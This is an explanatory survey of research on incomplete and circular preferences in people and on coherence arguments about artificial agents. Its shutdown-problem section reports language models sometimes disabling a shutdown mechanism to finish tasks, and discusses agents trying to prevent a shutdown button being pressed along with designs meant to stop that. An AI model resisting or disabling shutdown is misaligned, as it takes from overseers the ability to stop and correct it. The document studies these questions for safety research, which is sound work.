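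Economists have begun to look for incomplete preferences outside the laboratory, where people aren't offered a "don't know" option. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so people may be unable to compare two options whose ranges overlap. They show how researchers could use aggregate choices to reject the hypothesis that everyone's preferences are complete, and apply their method to the 2018 midterm elections in Ohio. However, Ribeiro and Cajueiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, prove that checking whether choices fit an incomplete ranking is computationally hard when researchers can't choose which sets of options people face.

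### Whether people accept the axioms

A person who breaks an axiom may be making a mistake by her own standards, or she may reject the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to tell these cases apart by asking people, before they chose, which rules they wanted to follow. They showed 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, six axioms written as simple rules about colored circles that stood for unknown lotteries.

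To give people's answers consequences, the researchers let them hand over a decision to a rule. If someone accepted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the rule could choose A over C for her. If she did not accept it, she would make that last choice herself. On average, about 85% of people accepted each axiom, with 83% accepting transitivity and 83% accepting independence. The researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A in the same case. Only about 11% accepted these, so people were not simply agreeing to whatever they saw.

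The participants then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Overall, people who had accepted an axiom violated it about as often as people who hadn't. Of those who had accepted transitivity, 43% violated it, and 75% of those who had accepted independence violated it.

The researchers then showed people each case where their choices violated an axiom they had accepted. People could change their choices, give up the axiom, do both or change nothing. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In 37%, they kept both the axiom and the choices that violated it.

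This supports the view that many violations are mistakes, since people changed their choices far more often than they gave up the rule. But it doesn't show that most violations are mistakes, because people changed their choices to fit the rule less than half the time. Those who kept both the rule and the choices that violated it may have thought it a good rule with exceptions, or may not have cared enough to change anything. People may also accept an abstract rule about circles without foreseeing the cases where they would dislike its results.

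Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) obtained a similar result in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, using choices that look more like real decisions. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, pointed out inconsistencies, and let them think again. On average, the reconsidered choices fitted all but one of the axioms better.

Other researchers are testing how far these results depend on the axiom and the method. Varaine reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and repeated their experiment to compare the axioms. The comparison matters because people could treat a violation of transitivity as a slip but stand by a violation of independence. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also ask people about both axioms and gambles and then let them revise their answers. In a 2026 version of the paper, they observe that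 all such experiments involve some "education" or "preaching". Explaining an axiom clearly may also make it sound more authoritative than it is.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's six axioms did not include completeness, and their subjects had to choose a lottery every time. Their results therefore suggest that people want to avoid cyclic preferences, but not that they want to be able to rank every pair of options.

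### Whether inconsistency costs money

Money-pump arguments describe how someone could exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that this happens. They found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, but none in which anyone repeatedly exploited a real person's circular choices among three or more options.

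Experiments have also found preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other. A trader can exploit this. Suppose a woman prefers ticket A, which has a high chance of a small prize, to ticket B, which has a low chance of a large one, but her lowest selling prices are $3 for A and $5 for B. The trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and buy A back for $3. She then has no ticket and is $2 poorer.

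Of 1,036 articles on reversals and the principle they violate, only four tested whether people lost money this way. In one, from 1990, Chu and Chu exploited their subjects' reversals as the trader does. Arkes and colleagues report that reversals fell from 39 to 5 in groups where Chu and Chu could do this at most twice, and from 55 to 1 after three transactions in a group with no limit. In two of the other experiments, most reversals also disappeared. In the fourth, people reversed their preferences as often as before but lost 39% less on each reversal.

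Arkes and colleagues emphasise that people soon learn to avoid the losses, so inconsistency does little lasting harm. But people did lose money until they changed their behaviour, and most of them stopped losing it by becoming more consistent. A defender of coherence arguments would predict this when a trader is present to exploit inconsistency. Most people face no such trader most of the time, so they may never have a reason to learn.

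Arkes and colleagues also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of people whose incoherence made them poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They also describe an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who violated expected utility theory and were inconsistent over time earned more on average than those who did neither. They add that the lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, since few researchers have looked for harm.

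In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), the economists Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman found evidence that inconsistent choices may make people poorer. They asked members of a large panel of Dutch households to divide money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, at varying rates of exchange. They scored each person by how close their choices came to maximising some utility function. Even after they allowed for differences in income and education, people with higher scores tended to have more household wealth.

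This need not contradict the review. Arkes and colleagues looked for cases in which a violation itself led to a loss, whereas Choi and colleagues found that consistent people tend to be richer. Consistency in the experiment might reflect something else that helps people build wealth, such as patience with numbers or care over decisions. A careless person might score badly on the task and also lose money by forgetting to compare mortgages, even if her circular preferences never lost her any. Wealth might also make people more consistent, if those with fewer money worries can concentrate better. To show that inconsistency causes the difference, researchers would have to make some people more consistent and see whether they became better off. Arkes's team also asked colleagues for examples in 2011, three years before Choi and colleagues published their study.

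Neither result shows how much gaps in a person's preferences harm her. The review covers circular preferences, reversals, framing effects and the influence of irrelevant options, but not completeness. In the Dutch experiment, everyone had to choose a division of the money, so someone with gaps might have picked one permissible division in one round and another in the next, and received a low score for choices that never went against her preferences.

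## What coherence arguments predict about artificial agents

People can live with inconsistent preferences for years, but an artificial agent might not keep them for long, because engineers can retrain it and it might one day rewrite its own program. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that a system able to improve itself would repair any preferences that made it waste resources. If its preferences were circular, it could spend everything it had switching between the same options, so it would do better by its own standards to remove the circularity. He expected such systems to become maximisers of expected utility.

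The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument with examples in which nobody exploits the agent. In one, a hospital pays $1 million for a treatment that saves one patient, but refuses to pay for treatments that would save ten others at $100,000 each. It could save nine more lives with the same money. Yudkowsky also suggested that a machine far more capable than people would at least look coherent to them, because they could not find a mistake in its choices to exploit.

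Both writers were making a prediction about what capable machines will be like, and it depends on four claims.

| Step | Claim |
|---|---|
| Exploitability | An agent that violates any of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms can be led into a sure loss. |
| Avoidance | Highly capable artificial agents will not be open to such losses. |
| Representation | An agent that satisfies the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. |
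| Informativeness | Knowing that an agent acts this way helps us predict what it will do. |

Representation is a theorem. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the other three claims.

### Where the prediction can fail

The exploitation argument fails for continuity, because nobody has found a money pump against agents like Tom, who violate it. Bales thinks a capable machine might well have preferences like Tom's. If it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, it would pay something to avoid any chance of that outcome. A swindler might promise it an infinite benefit in return for £100, but the machine could doubt the promise and look for a better way to spend £100 on the same goal. Bales accepts the exploitation arguments for the other axioms, but anyone who thinks Thornley's policy protects an agent with gaps in its preferences will also reject the argument for completeness.

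Bales argues against avoidance by pointing out that some successful institutions are exploitable. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences like Nadia's, yet companies survive in competitive markets. Immunity to money pumps may also have little value. An exploiter would have to know the machine's preferences, want to take advantage of them and control the goods it seeks. Someone in that position could often exploit the machine in other ways, by lying to it or by knowing more about the stock market, and a consistent ranking wouldn't protect it against either.

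Making a machine immune to exploitation also takes effort that engineers could instead spend on teaching it finance. Exact maximisation over detailed descriptions of the world is too hard to compute, so a real machine could at best approximate it.

Omohundro's argument omits another drawback of self-modification. Suppose the academic with circular preferences could build a successor to manage his career. To make its preferences consistent, he might have it rank the full professorship above the assistant post, although he prefers the assistant post himself. The successor would then pay to exchange the assistant post for the full professorship, which he would consider a change for the worse. Whichever preference he reverses, the successor would pay for some exchange that he considers worse. An agent with circular preferences therefore has reasons both for and against repairing them.

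Any behaviour fits some utility function, so we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises one. We also need to know roughly what its utility function is about. Bales suggests that we might learn this by studying current systems, if future ones are developed from them, or by assuming that simple utility functions are more likely.

### What training could still do

A defender of coherence arguments can make the weaker prediction that training should remove inconsistencies that hurt performance in situations the system often faces, since developers keep the systems that perform well and discard the others. Bales accepts that this selection may bring machines closer to maximising expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious risk.

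That is plausible for circular preferences and for waste like the hospital's, but less clear for gaps in a ranking. Training that penalises losses will favour agents that avoid them, but an agent can do so with either a complete ranking or gaps and a policy like Thornley's. A complete ranking may be easier to learn, since it needs no such policy. On the contract argument, a short-sighted agent might also gain from filling its gaps. Neither point shows that an agent would lose its gaps if its designers wanted to keep them.

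### Agents designed to have gaps

Some designers want agents with incomplete preferences because of the shutdown problem, which is to build an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, summarise two results that Thornley proved about this problem. The first is that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause it. The second is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

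The worry has some basis in current systems. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which several language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is meant to take precedence over a user's messages.

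Indifference to the button would not help much, because slightly improving either option would turn indifference into a preference. Thornley therefore proposes an agent with a gap in its preferences. It has preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time, but none between outcomes with different shutdown times. For example, a coin-collecting machine might prefer five coins to four when both come with shutdown at noon. But it would have no preference between five coins with shutdown at noon and eight coins with shutdown in the evening, and adding a coin to either option wouldn't change that.

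Suppose the machine could spend one coin to block the button, which would make it more likely to run until evening. Thornley wants it to refuse because, whenever it shut down, it would have one coin fewer than if it had left the button alone. The gap alone does not guarantee this. As in Mira's case of the marbles and matchsticks, an agent may prefer a gamble to what it has without preferring either result to what it has. So Thornley adds a condition on gambles: the agent must not choose an option that leaves it worse off for every possible time of shutdown.

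In 2024, Thornley and colleagues tried to train this pattern into very simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay their own shutdown. With an ordinary reward for coins, an agent would learn to choose whichever running time offered more of them. The researchers instead scored the coins as a share of the most available in the chosen running time, and reduced the reward each time the agent chose the same running time again in a series of rounds. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently and to choose randomly between running times. Random choice suggests a preference gap rather than indifference only if it continues when one option is made slightly better. This was an early experiment, and results from agents on a small grid provide little evidence about whether the method would work on a language model.

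Benavoli and colleagues want artificial agents to allow for gaps in people's preferences as well. Developers often train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, without letting them say that they can't compare the two. Someone who can't compare them may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A system that models her preferences as complete will treat the reversal as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a system has less reason to defer to a person when it models that person as making mistakes.

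They propose lexical priority for shutdown itself. Obeying a person's instruction to shut down or stay on would outweigh any amount of progress on the machine's task. These "non-Archimedean" preferences violate continuity, as Tom's do, and have the same drawback. If starting a task carried a one-in-a-trillion chance of later disobeying such an instruction, a machine that took the priority literally would never start.

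### How well a ranking fits language models' choices

Language models are the most capable artificial agents that researchers can test, so their choices offer some evidence about the prediction. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that the prediction must fail for them. A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next and uses those probabilities to produce its answer. In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 40% when asked whether A is true, 40% when asked about B, and 80% when asked about "A or B". If it always gives the more likely answer, it will deny A, deny B and affirm "A or B". Goldstein claims that for similar reasons a model's choices between actions must sometimes be circular when each question comes in a separate prompt, though perhaps not within a single conversation. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't establish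 how common circular choices are.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which started most of the recent measurement, found few inconsistencies in the preferences of 23 language models. The study used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Each prompt described two outcomes and required the model to choose the one it preferred by answering "A" or "B". The researchers usually repeated each question ten times and presented the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a statistical model that gives every outcome an average utility and a spread around it, so that outcomes with similar utilities produce mixed answers.

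In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the quarter that coin tosses would produce. Larger models' choices also fitted a utility function better, and their utilities for gambles came closer to the average utility of the prizes. All of these models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from before 2025, so the figures don't cover newer models.

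Newer models do at least as well on this kind of test. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between policies, or between numbers of lives saved across different countries, religions and animal species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the rest. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. The models' choices scored at or near the maximum for transitivity, and every model was risk-averse.

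A single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven models to compare 50 items in each of four areas: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. In the dilemmas, the models chose which of two people a runaway car would kill. GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

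Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ranking plus random error could explain such results. If it could, a model that chooses X over Y 80% of the time and Y over Z 70% of the time should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often in nearly every case, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed. But the test assumes that the error is equally large for every item. Mazeika and colleagues let it vary between outcomes, and a ranking with uneven errors can also break the rule. Such a ranking can't produce a circle like GPT-OSS's, in which the model more often than not chooses each option over the next and the last over the first.

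Chawla and colleagues favour the explanation that a model draws on several consistent rankings, much as the professor in Regenwetter and colleagues' example used a different one each day. A mixture of rankings often predicted new choices better than a single one. On the moral dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. These rankings may not reflect competing values, because some models also needed several rankings for city populations, where the differences reflect confusion about facts. DeepSeek-R1's main ranking put Denver 41st out of 50, but rankings with about two-fifths of the total weight put it third.

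### Wording, order and forced choice

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each described a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat questions. They tested each model on six sets of descriptions in two orders and did not pool answers to different prompts, which gave them 60 sets of 21 comparisons.

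| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with the likelier answer in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with an answer at least 90% likely in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives the exact probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Choices made by coin toss would pass the easiest of these tests only about once in 400 attempts, so the choices had a good deal of structure. But swapping the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok 4.1 Fast judged physical harm the worst violation in one order and the second least bad in the other. A model that always picks the first description will even produce a perfectly consistent ranking if the pairs always list the principles in the same sequence. Swapping the order then reverses that ranking.

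GPT-5.2 did best, passing the easiest test in 10 of its 12 sets. The models answered without reasoning first, and they might choose more consistently if they could reason beforehand.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all twelve sets, four of the five models passed both the easiest test and the mixture test, with physical harm ranked worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from single sets. Combining answers across prompts may also have affected the better results in other studies. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's fitted utilities barely changed with the language, punctuation, phrasing or labels of the options, but they had already averaged over the order of the options. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers from four wordings and both orders, so some of their rankings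 may come from differences between the prompts.

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging a model's answers over both orders of the options. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it tended to answer "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They interpret this as expressing indifference when the prompt offers no option for it, and they found that utilities fitted the other choices better once they counted such answers as ties. But a model with a gap in its preferences, or with no attitude to the outcomes, could answer the same way.

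None of these experiments can therefore establish whether language models have complete preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness and found that larger models were more decisive. Buchanan and Foster measure completeness as the probability that a model answers with one of the listed options. A person with the egg and the album would get the maximum score by naming either object. To detect a gap in a model's preferences, researchers would have to sweeten one option by a range of amounts, or let the model say that it can't rank the two, as Nielsen and Rigotti did with people.

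### Whether a good fit shows a preference

We can use a utility function to describe how a language model answers one prompt without learning much about the model. Buchanan and Foster prove that the standard way of picking the next word is mathematically the same as choosing the word with the highest utility after adding random noise to each word's utility. This holds for any language model, including one that produces nonsense. The proof doesn't guarantee that the utilities stay the same when the list of options changes, and the models did less well at keeping them stable. Moving an investment to another position on the list could change the utility the model assigned to it, and adding a clearly inferior third investment could change how strongly the model favoured one of the original two.

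We also can't infer from the fit where a ranking came from. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices then closely matched that attitude. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar utilities because developers train them on much the same text. Neither process involves an agent learning to avoid losses, so consistent choices in these models are weak evidence for Omohundro's mechanism.

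Mazeika and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the utilities are more than a summary of the model's answers. They could predict an outcome's utility from the model's internal activity, and the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But a model might encode utilities internally without using them to guide its other behavior, and naming a painting shows only what the model says it would choose.

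Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the utilities affect other behaviour. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures or translations for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt named an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other named one it had ranked low. Other language models then judged the two entries without knowing which prompt had produced each.

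| Comparison | How often judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' work (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The models could have done better, since a plea for effort improved their work. They also didn't ignore consequences altogether, because their work got worse when winning would fund something harmful.

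The result doesn't prove that the models have no preferences, since a person might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both out of professional habit. But an agent that maximised the fitted utilities and believed the prompt's description of the prize would have tried harder for the outcomes it ranked highly.
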